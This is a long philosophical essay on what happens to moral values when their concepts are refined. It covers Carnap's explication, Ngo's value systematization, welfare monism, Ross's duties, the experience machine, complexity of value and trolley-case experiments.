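# Simplifying or giving up moral values when concepts are refined

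## What happens to a value when its concept is refined

In ethics, a value is something a person cares about for its own sake, such as honesty, fairness or survival. To hold a value, a person needs some concept of what she cares about. People refine a concept when they replace a vague or mixed one with one that is more exact, more unified or better informed. Often the new concept covers most, but not all, of what they cared about under the old one. They can stop caring about the rest, which gives them a simpler set of values, or keep caring about it and accept a more complicated set. Philosophers have met this choice in debates about welfare, punishment, personal identity and the size of future populations, and they have no agreed method for making it.

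Many people who care about eating healthily think of healthiness as something certain foods simply have. A nutritionist defines it by calories and milligrams of each nutrient. Suppose a shopper who has always bought organic vegetables learns the nutritionist's concept, and organic and ordinary carrots turn out to be the same on every measure. She may decide that she only ever wanted nutrition and had been wrong about the carrots, or she may find that she still wants the organic ones. *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* (2018), a blog essay on how rules of thumb become values, lists insisting on organic food without any quantifiable benefit as a value that some people endorse. The nutritional data can't settle which response is right. The general question is when someone who gives up such a value has corrected a mistake, and when she has lost something she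 cared about.

### Carnap's explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the best-known account of how to replace a concept deliberately. He called the procedure explication and set it out most fully in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap, the theorist starts with an unclear concept and uses examples to specify which of its uses matter for the purpose at hand. The logician Alfred Tarski, for instance, wanted a more exact concept of truth for "true sentence" but not for "true friend". The theorist then constructs a new concept and judges it by four criteria, each a matter of degree. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to take over its intended uses. It should also be exact and fruitful, which for Carnap meant roughly that scientists or logicians can use it to state general laws or theorems. The fourth criterion,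 simplicity, only decides between candidates that already do well on the other three.

*On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) works through Carnap's example of replacing warmth with temperature. When one thing feels warmer than another, it usually has the higher temperature, so the old and new concepts are similar. Thermometers give temperature exact rules of use, and temperature appears in the ideal gas law. Both the rules and the law are simple. The old and new concepts don't have to agree on every case. Common sense once counted whales as fish, and Carnap was content for biologists to exclude them because the new classification served biological research better. So explication permits losses, even of clear cases, if it gains enough elsewhere.

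Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness is hard to apply to moral concepts, because it is odd to expect general laws about cruelty or fairness. Pinder notes that other philosophers have called the criterion inappropriate for normative concepts. He proposes judging fruitfulness by whatever aim led the theorist to want a new concept. That seems right, but people who disagree about giving up part of a value often disagree about what the concept was for. An official who needs "fair" to divide a public budget and a woman who uses it to complain about her brother's larger inheritance may well accept different replacements.

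### The objection that this changes the subject

The philosopher P. F. Strawson, who preferred to study concepts as ordinary speakers use them, objected in 1963 that an exact scientific concept cannot solve a philosophical problem about an everyday one. He wrote that offering the scientific concept is "to change the subject", like handing a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart.

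Pinder reconstructs the objection with a puzzle. A plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there is no reason to say that only Jessica or only Luke is wrong, so it seems that the plate is neither, which is hard to believe. If we replace warmth with temperature, the puzzle disappears, because the plate has one temperature whatever anybody feels, and at least one of the two has misjudged it. But this doesn't show which step of the original argument was wrong, or why it looked sound. Perhaps people use "warm" both to track a property of objects and to report how objects feel. The puzzle depends on both uses, so it doesn't arise for temperature, which serves only the first.

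Carnap answered Strawson with an analogy. Natural language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs but crude at most of them. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, and nobody accuses him of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. The philosopher Patrick Maher pointed out the flaw, and Pinder agrees with him. The bacteriologist never had a question about the pocketknife, whereas Strawson's philosopher does have a question about the everyday concept. Carnap also argued that many problems in ordinary language come from its vagueness, and that nobody should regret losing them. This is easier to accept for plates than for values. If a refined concept of loyalty no longer covers standing by a friend who is in the wrong, it isn't obvious that a person who cared about that has been freed from a confusion.

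Part of the dispute goes away once one asks whether the old concept stays in use. In Pinder's terms, a full explication replaces the old concept in some field of inquiry, while a partial one leaves both in use there. Strawson's charge applies only to full replacement. A theorist who keeps both concepts can prove something about the exact one and then argue, by analogy, that it probably holds of the vague one too. Even a physicist who has given up "warmer" in the laboratory can still use it at dinner to compare the potatoes with the carrots. The moral counterpart would be to use a concept of welfare for hospital budgets and keep loyalty for friendships. That works until one decision involves both, as when an official has to choose between a friend and a slightly better candidate. She then has to decide which concept governs, a choice that partial replacement had only postponed.

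Philosophers now discuss these questions under the name of conceptual engineering. Huang (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering, Folk Commitments, and Reflective Equilibrium*, treats the worry about changing the subject as the "discontinuity challenge". One prevailing answer is, roughly, that the subject stays the same if the new concept does the job of the old one. Huang thinks this answer has problems. Brun (2015) characterizes explication as re-engineering for theoretical purposes and distinguishes it from re-engineering for other purposes. The distinction matters for moral concepts because people use most of them to decide what to do and how to treat each other. A replacement could work very well in a theory of ethics but poorly for the people who lived by the old concept.

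### Four results for the value

When explication refines a concept, several things can happen to the value attached to it. The value may carry over intact. For example, someone who loved whales when she thought they were fish can love them just as much after learning that they are mammals.

When its concept is refined, a value may merge into a broader one. In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo gives the example of a person with many separate concerns about humans harming nature who comes to think of herself as an environmentalist. She still cares about a particular river or wood, but now as part of a single concern for the environment.

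A value may split into several when its concept is refined. Carnap found that scientists who speak of evidence "confirming" a hypothesis conflate two ideas. In one sense, evidence E confirms hypothesis H when the probability of H given E, P(H | E), is above some threshold. In the other, E confirms H when it raises the probability of H, so that P(H | E) is greater than P(H). A hypothesis whose probability rises from 2% to 10% is confirmed in the second sense, but not in the first unless the threshold is low. Similarly, the shopper's "healthy" may have covered both nutrition and naturalness, and once she sees this she has to ask how much she cares about each.

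A value may also lose the thing it was about. The clearest cases involve what philosophers call thick concepts, such as cruelty and courage, which describe and evaluate at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "blasphemous" as a term that atheists are likely to reject, and "chaste" and "lewd" as terms that many people reject along with the sexual morality behind them. An atheist rejects "blasphemous" because they think there is no God to offend, whereas a person who gives up "lewd" agrees that overt sexual displays exist but doesn't condemn them for being overtly sexual.

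Philosophers dispute whether she can do this consistently. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that some evaluations follow from plain descriptions. For example, anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating lack of respect must accept that it is rude. A common reply is that the same inference fails for "lewd", because people can recognize an overt sexual display without thinking it bad in any way. On this view, description and evaluation are separable, so a person can drop the value while still accepting all the facts. John McDowell doubted that the two can be separated so neatly. He thought that an outsider who could not enter into the outlook behind a thick concept, even in imagination, could not work out which new cases the insiders would apply it to. If he is right, a replacement built from neutral descriptions will miss some of the cases that mattered, and its designer may be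 unable to say which.

### Ngo's account of merging

Ngo's essay is mostly about merging, which he calls value systematization, in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He wrote it to explain how the values of artificial agents might change, but he builds the idea from human examples. He defines values as concepts that an agent finds desirable in themselves. Happiness, freedom, respect and love are among the central human ones. Goals are outcomes that instantiate values, such as a successful career. Strategies matter only as means, and people typically discard them when they stop being useful. Ngo admits that the lines between these are blurred, but merging can turn a value into a strategy. For example, a person who values honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty matters only for its effects, and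 start to lie whenever lying is useful.

Ngo models the revision of values on the revision of beliefs. For example, physicists came to see Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and biologists came to see most animal behaviour as a set of traits that increase genetic fitness. Revising beliefs means trading simplicity against fit with the data, whereas revising values means trading simplicity against preserving existing values and goals, which Ngo calls conservatism (in a non-political sense). Utilitarianism is his clearest example. It replaces many moral intuitions (judgments that seem right before anyone applies a theory) with a concern to maximize welfare, and it gives definite answers where earlier views gave none. But utilitarians have to "bite many bullets", accepting conclusions that most people find wrong, so the view appeals mainly to people who care far more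 about simplicity than conservatism. Other simplifications preserve more of a person's existing values, for example when her concern for the people around her widens to include strangers.

The comparison with science has a weak point. A physicist who ignores her data will make false predictions. The "data" for a value are the person's other values, and if she drops one of them, it is not clear that anything outside her will show she was wrong. A commenter on Ngo's post asks why someone who cares about X, Y and Z would start to care about W instead, if W is a simple formula that generates all three and so a convenient summary of them.

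Ngo replied that the old values were never as well defined as this supposes. Before a person systematizes her values, she has no procedure for cases where two of her rules conflict, and she often can't answer questions such as what counts as lying. He therefore thinks that if she conserves her values, they will make less sense and leave many cases open, but if she simplifies them, what she cares about may change a great deal.

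This is a good answer to the objection, but I think it supports less than it appears to.

 

It shows that a person has reason to make her values more exact, but not that she has reason to have fewer of them. Another comment under Ngo's post describes the alternative. When two rules clash, a person can add a special case that settles which rule wins there, and keep adding more, much as chess experts learn ever finer exceptions to the principles they started with. Her values then become both more definite and more complicated. Carnap treated exactness and simplicity separately and ranked simplicity last, whereas Ngo uses "simplicity" to mean both.

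Ngo wrote that morality is where humans have the strongest instinct to systematize their preferences, and that they rarely feel the urge to do so with their taste in food. *Morality seems like the domain where humans have the strongest instinct*, another comment that circulates separately, restricts this claim to modern, educated Westerners, who may have picked up the habit from science and applied it to values. If so, the attraction of a simple moral theory is weak evidence that the theory is right, and Ngo does not claim otherwise. Later in the discussion he wrote that people should neither fully systematize their values nor fully conserve them, and that finding the right amount of systematizing, if there is one, would require a theory of cognition and morality that nobody has yet.

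### Reflective equilibrium

How far values can be merged depends on how many basic values there are. Monists about value hold that there is one, and pluralists hold that there are several that do not reduce to one another. Pluralists therefore expect something to be left over after merging, where a monist would suspect an error or an unfinished analysis.

Most moral philosophers, whatever their view, weigh such remainders using a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the mutual adjustment of judgments and principles until they agree. A person starts from considered judgments, which she makes when she is well informed, calm and has nothing to gain from the answer, and looks for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises one or the other. In the narrow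 version, she mostly smooths out irregularities in what she already thought. In the wide version, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from outside ethics, and her views may change a great deal.

Philosophers disagree about how much weight the starting judgments should have. Catherine Elgin gives them a presumption in their favour, while Michael DePaul allows for something like a moral conversion, in which a person rejects her initial beliefs wholesale. This is close to the question of how much conservatism is right, so the method structures the choice but doesn't settle how much giving up a judgment should count against a principle. Rawls also allowed people to set aside judgments that they make with hesitation. Joseph Raz objected that low confidence is a reason to expect that a judgment will be rejected in the end, but not a reason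 to exclude it at the start. The objection matters for remainders, since a person whose new principle covers nearly everything may well feel hesitant about the rest. *Is There a Defensible Conception of Reflective Equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun 2024) surveys the many other objections to the method. Philosophers have also built a formal model of it, which bears on population ethics.

### Eight sources of pressure

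The eight cases that follow differ in what puts the value under pressure. Welfare is under pressure from the appeal of a single explanation for everything good. The distinction between doing harm and allowing it is hard to state exactly, and some philosophers doubt that it matters in itself once it has been stated. Purity faces evidence about the psychology of the people who value it. Concern for survival comes under pressure from an analysis of what personal identity consists in, and deserved punishment from doubts about whether anyone has the free will it seems to require. In Oregon in 1990 the pressure was practical, because officials had to rank medical treatments and used a formula. In population ethics several convictions contradict one another, so people have to give up at least one. The last case concerns artificial agents, whose goals may refer to objects that drop out of their ontology,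 the set of things they use to describe the world.

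## Reducing everything good to welfare

Welfare monists hold that only welfare, meaning how well lives go for those who live them, is good for its own sake. According to hedonism, the oldest version of this view, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. Hedonists accept that people care about honesty, justice and knowledge, but claim that whatever deserves care in these things is either a kind of pleasure or a means to it. If they are right, people lose nothing when they stop valuing honesty for its own sake.

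Part of the appeal of reducing everything good to welfare is practical, since a monist has only one basic value to measure and doesn't have to explain how several compare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), a monist has done much of the hard work once she has settled what that value is, though her theory may be too simple to describe the choices people actually face.

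### Honesty, justice and knowledge as means to pleasure

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism, reduced everything good to welfare in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He assessed an act by the pleasures and pains it produces, considering how intense, long-lasting, likely and near they are, whether they lead to further pleasures or pains, and how many people feel them. Other values had to fit into this scheme. He wrote that a falsehood with no material effects can never be an offence under the principle of utility. On this view, lying is usually wrong, but only because of its effects. If a seller lies about a lame horse, for example, the buyer loses money and his neighbours become slower to trust the next seller.

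That covers most of what people dislike about lying, but not a lie that does no harm. Suppose a man tells his dying mother that her lost dog has come home, and she dies happier without finding out. Many people would forgive him but still think he had done something that needed forgiving, while on Bentham's account he did nothing wrong. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick took this reasoning further in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), concluding that secrecy can make an act right that would otherwise be wrong, and that utilitarians should keep this opinion fairly secret too.

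Bentham called justice an "imaginary personage" whose orders are simply those of utility in certain kinds of case. Sidgwick noticed that the greatest-happiness principle gives no reason to choose between distributions with the same total, so he added a principle of equality that applies only to such ties. For example, if one policy gives two people 50 units of happiness each and another gives one of them 90 and the other 10, equality favors the first. But if the second policy gave them 91 and 10, Sidgwick's view would favor it because its total is one unit higher. Most people who care about fair shares also care about them in many cases where the totals differ.

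Bentham wrote that push-pin, a children's game, is worth as much as music and poetry if it gives as much pleasure. Sidgwick considered a harder case, that of a man who would rather know the truth than rely on comfortable fictions, even if he expects the truth to hurt. He granted that such a man wants his mind to stand in a certain relation to the world, and not just to be in a pleasant state. But Sidgwick thought that anyone who reflects "in a cool hour", a phrase he took from Joseph Butler, can justify the importance of knowledge only by its contribution to happiness. He added that people generally praise knowledge, beauty and the like roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce. This pattern of praise is evidence of a sort for his view, but his claim about calm reflection appeals to the reader's own judgment and has no force for someone who reflects calmly and disagrees.

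Utilitarians also have an explanation of why mere means feel like ends. John Stuart Mill, Bentham's successor, compared virtue to money, which people first want for what it buys and later want for itself. The Effective Altruism Forum post *issues in meta normative ethics* extends the comparison to truth-telling, rights and democracy, which societies may have developed as reliable ways of getting good results. It concludes that, given such a history, it isn't obvious what to do. That seems right, since a man who marries for money and later comes to love his wife has no reason to think the love is a mistake.

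Sidgwick himself ended up with two principles, that a person should pursue her own happiness and that she should pursue the general happiness, and he had no way to rank them. He could find no argument that a person is irrational if she prefers her own happiness to everybody else's.

### Whether welfare is a single value

A monist can recover much of what hedonism leaves out by using a broader notion of welfare. Knowledge and friendship, for example, may make a life better even when they are not pleasant. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "well-being" may then be a single word for a group of things, such as pleasure, health and a sense of achievement. A theorist who says that only well-being matters, and means the whole group, is in effect a pluralist.

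Even pleasure may not be one thing. Mill thought the pleasures of the intellect were so superior to those of the body that no quantity of bodily pleasure could outweigh them. If both were amounts of the same thing, enough of the lower kind should outweigh the higher, so many philosophers read Mill as believing in at least two basic goods. On another reading he is a monist, and the one good is whatever experienced judges would prefer. But then the judges' preference is what makes something valuable, and they may prefer many different things. Shelly Kagan has argued that an account of what makes a life go well also needs an account of what makes it go badly, and pain may be more than a lack of pleasure.

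Ruth Chang says that the simpler a monist's account of the good is, the less of the complexity of actual choices it can explain, and that making it more complex brings it closer to pluralism. So the claim that everything good comes down to welfare is often less of a simplification than it sounds, because it is most plausible when "welfare" is meant broadly but makes people's values much simpler only when the word is meant narrowly.

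### Ross's list of duties

The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross thought the attempt premature. In *The Right and the Good* (1930) he listed seven basic duties: to keep promises, make up for wrongs one has done, return favours, distribute happiness according to merit, help others, improve oneself and avoid injuring anyone. He included honesty under keeping promises, because he thought people who enter a conversation implicitly promise to tell the truth. He called these duties *prima facie*, meaning each one holds unless a weightier one overrides it.

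Ross's main argument against monism compares keeping a promise with breaking it to do slightly more good. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for him, that breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, to whom you have promised nothing, and that all other consequences are equal. A utilitarian has to say that you should break the promise. Ross thought it obvious that you shouldn't, and that a promise therefore has some weight beyond its results. But he thought a large enough benefit to B would justify breaking it.

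Utilitarians usually answer that broken promises damage trust, but Ross had ruled this out by stipulating that the other consequences were equal. R. M. Hare had a better reply in *Moral Thinking* (1981). People acquire their moral intuitions in ordinary life, where broken promises nearly always do damage, and Hare saw no reason to trust those intuitions in a case invented to exclude the damage. This is a fair doubt about the example, but it doesn't show that the intuition is wrong, only that a utilitarian can explain why people would have it anyway.

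Ross expected the complaint that his list of duties was unsystematic. He replied that loyalty to the facts is worth more than "a symmetrical architectonic or a hastily reached simplicity". By the facts he meant the considered convictions of thoughtful people, which he took to be the data of ethics much as sense perceptions are the data of science. He was willing to simplify where the data allowed it. For instance, he thought that justice and self-improvement could both come under the duty to produce good, and that all good things are good because of some property they share. But he could find no such property shared by all the duties.

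A longer list of duties is harder to apply. Ross gave no general ranking of them, so when two conflict a person has to judge the particular case, and he admitted that she may get it wrong. Pluralists reply that this is what hard choices are like. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams (who also thought that moral theorists work with too few ethical ideas) argued that someone can choose correctly and still reasonably regret the option she turned down, which is odd if she only chose more of a thing over less of it. Thomas Hurka has answered that a monist can feel regret too. A father who can take only one of his daughters to the theatre may regret the pleasure the other misses, even though he was choosing between two pleasures.

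The everyday experience of having many values is also only weak evidence against monism. A monist can separate the standard that makes acts right from the method people should use to choose them. If people produce more welfare by thinking about friendship and honesty than by calculating welfare, a monist will want them to think about friendship and honesty. A monist would therefore also expect people to feel that they have many values. Testing whether people value anything apart from welfare requires a case where acting on another value, such as honesty, would not produce the most welfare.

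### The experience machine

Robert Nozick supplied such a case in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you are actually floating in a tank with electrodes on your head. You choose your experiences from a large library two years at a time, coming out briefly to make each new choice. Inside, you believe that everything is really happening. Others can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay out and look after them. If only experiences matter, you have every reason to plug in.

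Nozick thought people would refuse, and suggested three reasons. They want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no answer to whether somebody in a tank is brave or kind. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have built. All three reasons concern the relation between mind and world that Sidgwick had considered and set aside.

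Felipe De Brigard suspected that many people refuse to enter an experience machine because of status quo bias, the tendency to prefer a state of affairs because it is the existing one. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), he reversed the choice by asking American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along, by mistake, and could now leave. Of those told nothing specific about their life outside, 46% chose to stay. So did 87% of those told they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, and 50% of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Each group had only about two dozen students, so the difference between 46% and 50% comes to one student.

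These results weaken Nozick's argument. If contact with reality mattered greatly to nearly everyone, most of the students should have left for Monaco. But the ones who stayed weren't necessarily choosing pleasure, since staying also meant keeping the only family and friends they remembered. And about half of the first group left for a life they knew nothing about. Status quo bias can't explain their choice, because it favors staying in the machine.

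Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014). When he put Nozick's scenario to students, 84% refused to connect, some for reasons the scenario had ruled out, such as the risk of the machine breaking down. He then described a stranger who discovers that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and that nearly all his best experiences came from the machine. Weijers asked which life would now be best for the stranger, leaving aside the effects on anyone else. Neither life would be a change for the stranger, and the participants had no personal stake in the choice. This time, 55% favoured the machine.

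Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared responses to Nozick's machine and to two pills in *Nozick's Experience Machine: An Empirical Study* (2018). Only 29% of their participants would plug into the machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave them similarly pleasant experiences, and 89% would take a pill that improved their overall functioning. Some of the resistance to the machine therefore seems to come from dislike of the tank and electrodes. A hedonist would find the increase from 53% to 89% harder to explain, because someone who functions better still has to go out and live her life.

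The change of framing between Weijers's two scenarios shifts nearly 40 percentage points of responses from reality to the machine. The questions differ in several ways, so this can't be a clean measure of status quo bias, but the shift is too large to ignore. Even with the new framing, 45% still recommended a life they knew would be less enjoyable. A hedonist has to say that all of them were mistaken about what is good for the stranger.

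Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that they may well be. He suggested that people learn to care about reality because keeping track of it generally makes them happier, and that the preference then persists in a case where it no longer does. This argument repeats Mill's point about money and has the same weakness. Evolutionary biologists explain the desire for pleasure in much the same way, since it led animals to food and mates. If a history of usefulness discredits the wish for reality, it should also discredit the wish for pleasure.

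### Yudkowsky's argument that human values are complex

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, based an argument for pluralism on that evolutionary history. He published the argument on LessWrong, a discussion site he founded, and LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* summarizes it. Natural selection favours whatever leads to surviving descendants. It produced animals with separate drives, such as hunger, lust, curiosity and affection, each of which had helped their ancestors to reproduce, rather than animals that want descendants and work out how to get them. The drives go on working when they no longer serve that purpose. Couples who use contraception, for example, still want sex. No single aim in the mind ever organized these drives, so there is no reason to expect them to reduce to one thing, or to each other.

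As evidence of the variety of human values, the wiki quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, fair distribution, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Yudkowsky claims that such a list has high Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. A one-line program can print a million zeros, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses would normally need to contain the whole sequence. Yudkowsky thinks human values are more like the coin tosses.

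The second part of the argument, which the wiki calls the fragility of value, is that leaving out a single value can ruin an outcome. A person who dials only nine of the ten digits of a friend's phone number correctly doesn't reach someone 90% similar to the friend. Similarly, a future with everything people value except novelty might consist of individuals replaying one perfect experience forever, which most people would find terrible.

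Fragility does not follow from complexity, however. If the worth of an outcome is the *sum* of its scores for friendship, knowledge, novelty and so on, a zero for novelty removes only that score. If the worth is the *product* of the scores, a zero for novelty makes the whole outcome worthless. The phone number behaves like a product, and the example of the endless replay suggests that novelty does too. But people manage without some of the items on Frankena's list. A hermit, for example, has little or no reputation but may still have a good life.

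Wei Dai, a cryptographer who often wrote on LessWrong, argued in January 2010 that the best outcome under complex values might still be fairly simple. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, he held that human values have many components that don't reduce to each other, but most don't grow with the resources available. A woman with a few close friends, for example, doesn't want a billion more. The few components that do grow could come to dominate a rich enough future. If the components simply add up, as Dai assumed, a plan that served only those few could capture almost all the possible value. This is only limited comfort to a monist, because it doesn't show what matters in a life with ordinary resources.

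### Values that people would keep on reflection

In a July 2011 post, *What's wrong with simplicity of value?*, Dai questioned whether human values are complex. He accepted the evolutionary account of what people want now. But he took a person's actual values to be those she would endorse in reflective equilibrium, and she might give up many of her present motives in reaching it. Those motives could turn out to be mere behaviour, like the involuntary cursing of some people with Tourette's syndrome, which belongs in a full description of a person but not in a description of her values. The wiki page similarly allows that it is coherent to suppose that only some values are morally relevant, and that those are few enough to state.

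One commenter asked whether Dai would really give up boredom, which keeps people from endlessly replaying the same experience, or sympathy for other conscious humans. Dai thought he might. He traced his dislike of a future without boredom to a dislike of things that look too easy, and suspected that this came from wanting others to see him as someone who enjoys a challenge. He didn't think that was a good basis for a value. He also said that when he thought about sympathy for long enough, it became unclear why he would want to keep it.

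Dai then thought a person should ask which of her feelings to turn into values in the first place, rather than which values to discard. Each value would then need a reason to be included, whereas someone who asks what to discard starts with all her values and needs a reason to drop any. This change matters more than any of his examples, because it gives no weight to what Ngo calls conservatism, and a test that strict is likely to leave anyone with simple values. Pleasure would probably fail it too, since people usually have no further reason for wanting to enjoy themselves.

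Another commenter replied that it is the claim of simplicity that needs evidence, because very few of the sets of values an agent could have are simple. The commenter argued that human brains are full of accidental complexity and that nobody built them around a clean statement of goals, so expecting a simple summary of one is like expecting the air molecules in a room to gather in one corner on a regular grid. Dai answered that this assumes the complexity is relevant, which was the point at issue. A third participant asked why simplicity should count as rare, given that much of mathematics is simple.

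The reply succeeds against anyone who assumes by default that values are simple, but it is weaker against Dai, who claimed only that nobody had shown his considered values to be complex. Both sides were arguing about what to assume by default, and neither had much evidence about what people endorse after long reflection.

One participant in the discussion observed that utilitarianism is not very simple once someone tries to state it exactly. A utilitarian has to say what counts as a pleasure, how to count individuals, whether to maximize the total or the average, and what to do if the universe is infinite. A small change in any of these answers can lead to very different recommendations. He also thought the wish for varied experience or for the protection of loved ones was not much more arbitrary than a form of hedonism detailed enough to answer all these questions, so people who reflected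 on both would probably keep both or discard both.

Metaethics also affects the answer. A commenter on Dai's earlier post, *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, notes that simple values fit well with moral realism. If value depends on what human beings are like, it can be as complicated as they are. The commenter cites a survey in which 56.3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards realism and 27.7% towards anti-realism. That is a reason not to dismiss simple values outright, though a realist such as Ross can accept a long list of duties. Whether simplicity is a sign of truth in ethics is a separate dispute.

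### How the first theory someone meets can decide the rest

If reflection can remove values, it matters how people reflect. Five months earlier, in *Why Do We Engage in Moral Simplification?* (14 February 2011), Dai had proposed that when most of people's judgments on a subject fit a pattern and a few don't, they treat the few as errors and replace them with what the pattern implies. This rule of thumb works well in geometry. A person's guesses about which of two shapes is bigger will mostly agree with the mathematical concept of area, and when she learns the concept, she has good reason to correct the guesses that disagree.

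In ethics, the same rule can lead people to different theories. Dai asked why some LessWrong members were utilitarians and others egoists, who believe morality means serving one's own interests. They may have started with different intuitions, or with the same ones in different strengths. But he also saw that they could have started with identical intuitions and met the theories in a different order. Each person accepts the first theory that fits her intuitions well enough, the theory changes those intuitions, and its rivals then fit them too badly to be worth considering.

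A small example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a student has firm views about ten cases and accepts any theory that matches at least seven of them. Theory A matches her views on cases 1 to 7, and theory B matches them on cases 4 to 10. If she hears about A first, she accepts it and changes her mind about cases 8, 9 and 10. When she later hears about B, it matches her views only on cases 4 to 7, so she rejects it. If she had heard about B first, she would have accepted it and rejected A for the same reason. Either way, she would feel that she had compared the theories and chosen the one that fits.

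Dai offered no data, and the mechanism depends on how far people's intuitions move. One commenter thought they hardly move. On his view, people profess simple theories because these are useful in arguments, but keep acting from the same complicated motives. Dai agreed that nobody follows a theory to all its conclusions, but thought that both intuitions and actions shift towards it. Another commenter suggested that people usually keep an intuition that doesn't fit but reclassify it as a useful means or a leftover from evolution, as Mill and Silverstein do.

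Some experimental evidence supports a related effect. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that the order in which professional philosophers read a set of moral dilemmas influenced their verdicts and the general principles they endorsed afterwards. The philosophers were no less susceptible than other people. The study varied the order of cases within a single sitting, and whether the order of theories has effects that last for years remains untested.

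If it does, someone who has given up a value for the sake of a theory has reason to doubt the decision, but not yet to reverse it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* also starts from the idea that a person who had developed differently would have had different moral views. It allows her either to move towards the views of others or to keep her own and treat agreement as useful only for compromise. One of Dai's commenters said that if he found he had adopted a theory only because he heard of it first, he would want to go back to his earlier morality. That may not be possible, since on Dai's account the theory has by then changed the intuitions he would go back to. Dai's own rule was to do nothing irreversible until he better understood what was going on, and he thought adopting a moral system might be irreversible.

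## Dropping the distinction between doing harm and allowing it

To a utilitarian, a death counts the same whether someone caused it or only failed to prevent it. Most people disagree. They think a man who holds a child under water does something much worse than a man who lets her drown because he doesn't want to get wet. On their view, it takes more to justify doing harm than to justify allowing an equal harm. A person who gives up this distinction has to rethink many ordinary choices. For example, if she buys a suit with money that would have saved a stranger, she can no longer excuse herself by saying she didn't kill anybody.

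Utilitarians can explain why people distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. A rule against killing is a good rule of thumb because killers usually intend harm and may well kill again, whereas everyone fails to prevent a great many deaths every day. The dispute is about whether the distinction still matters when intentions, risks and side effects are equal.

The distinction between doing harm and allowing it is also hard to define. On the usual view, a doctor who switches off a dying patient's ventilator at the patient's request lets him die, but a greedy nephew who sneaks in and flips the same switch kills him. Both make the same movement with the same result, so the distinction can't just be between moving and keeping still.

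### The trolley cases

Philosophers have tested the distinction mostly on trolley cases. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1985 version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think he may throw it. The distinction allows for this, since saving five lives might be enough to justify killing one. But then a surgeon should also be free to kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others, which hardly anyone accepts. In another case, which Thomson described in 1976, someone on a footbridge can stop the trolley only by pushing a stranger into its path. Many people who would throw the switch would refuse to push the stranger.

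The bystander, the surgeon and the person who pushes all kill one to save five, so the difference between killing and letting die can't explain why only the bystander may act. In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, Michael Zhao lists four explanations for the footbridge case. One, which Thomson discussed, is a rule against using people as means. Philippa Foot argued that the person who pushes initiates a harm, and John Mikhail that pushing is a physical assault. Frances Kamm pointed to the causal order, in which the stranger's death comes about more directly than the good it does.

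Other cases seem to be counterexamples to these rules. Foot's rule lets the bystander redirect an existing threat but forbids him to start a new one. Kamm imagined five people sitting on a large turntable in the trolley's path. Someone can swing them clear, but the turntable will then strike and kill another person. Turning it creates a new threat, yet Kamm thought doing so was permissible. Thomson's loop case challenges the rule about means. The side track curves back towards the five, and only the body of the one person on it will stop the trolley. The bystander needs that body just as much as the person on the footbridge does, but Thomson thought he could still throw the switch.

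Philosophers have usually responded by adding conditions. In one of Kamm's later cases, a deadly tractor is also heading for the five, and if the trolley turns, it will hit a person whose body will stop the tractor. In a second version, the turning trolley still hits the person, but it also presses a switch that stops the tractor, so hitting the person doesn't help save the five. In *Moral Overfitting*, Audrey Powers counted 25 cases under "trolley problem" in the index of Kamm's 2022 book, many with their own variations.

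Peter Unger concluded instead that many of people's reactions to such cases are mistaken. As Michael Huemer reports in *Revisionary Intuitionism* (2008), Unger thought that the rules that best explained these reactions across a long series of cases were silly. One rule was that moving a person into a dangerous object is harder to justify than moving the object into the person. Another was that speeding an object up is harder to justify than slowing it down.

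### What the experiments found

Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and Variations in Moral Decisions Made in 42 Countries by 70,000 Participants*, collected answers to three of these cases through a website. On average across countries, 81% accepted the sacrifice in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. The order was the same in every country, so it is unlikely to come from one culture's customs. The participants were volunteers, so the exact percentages may not hold for whole populations.

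The one person's body is a means of saving the five in the loop and footbridge cases but not in the switch case. If that difference were all that mattered, the larger drop in approval should come between the switch and the loop. Instead, approval falls by 9 percentage points from the switch to the loop and by 21 from the loop to the footbridge.

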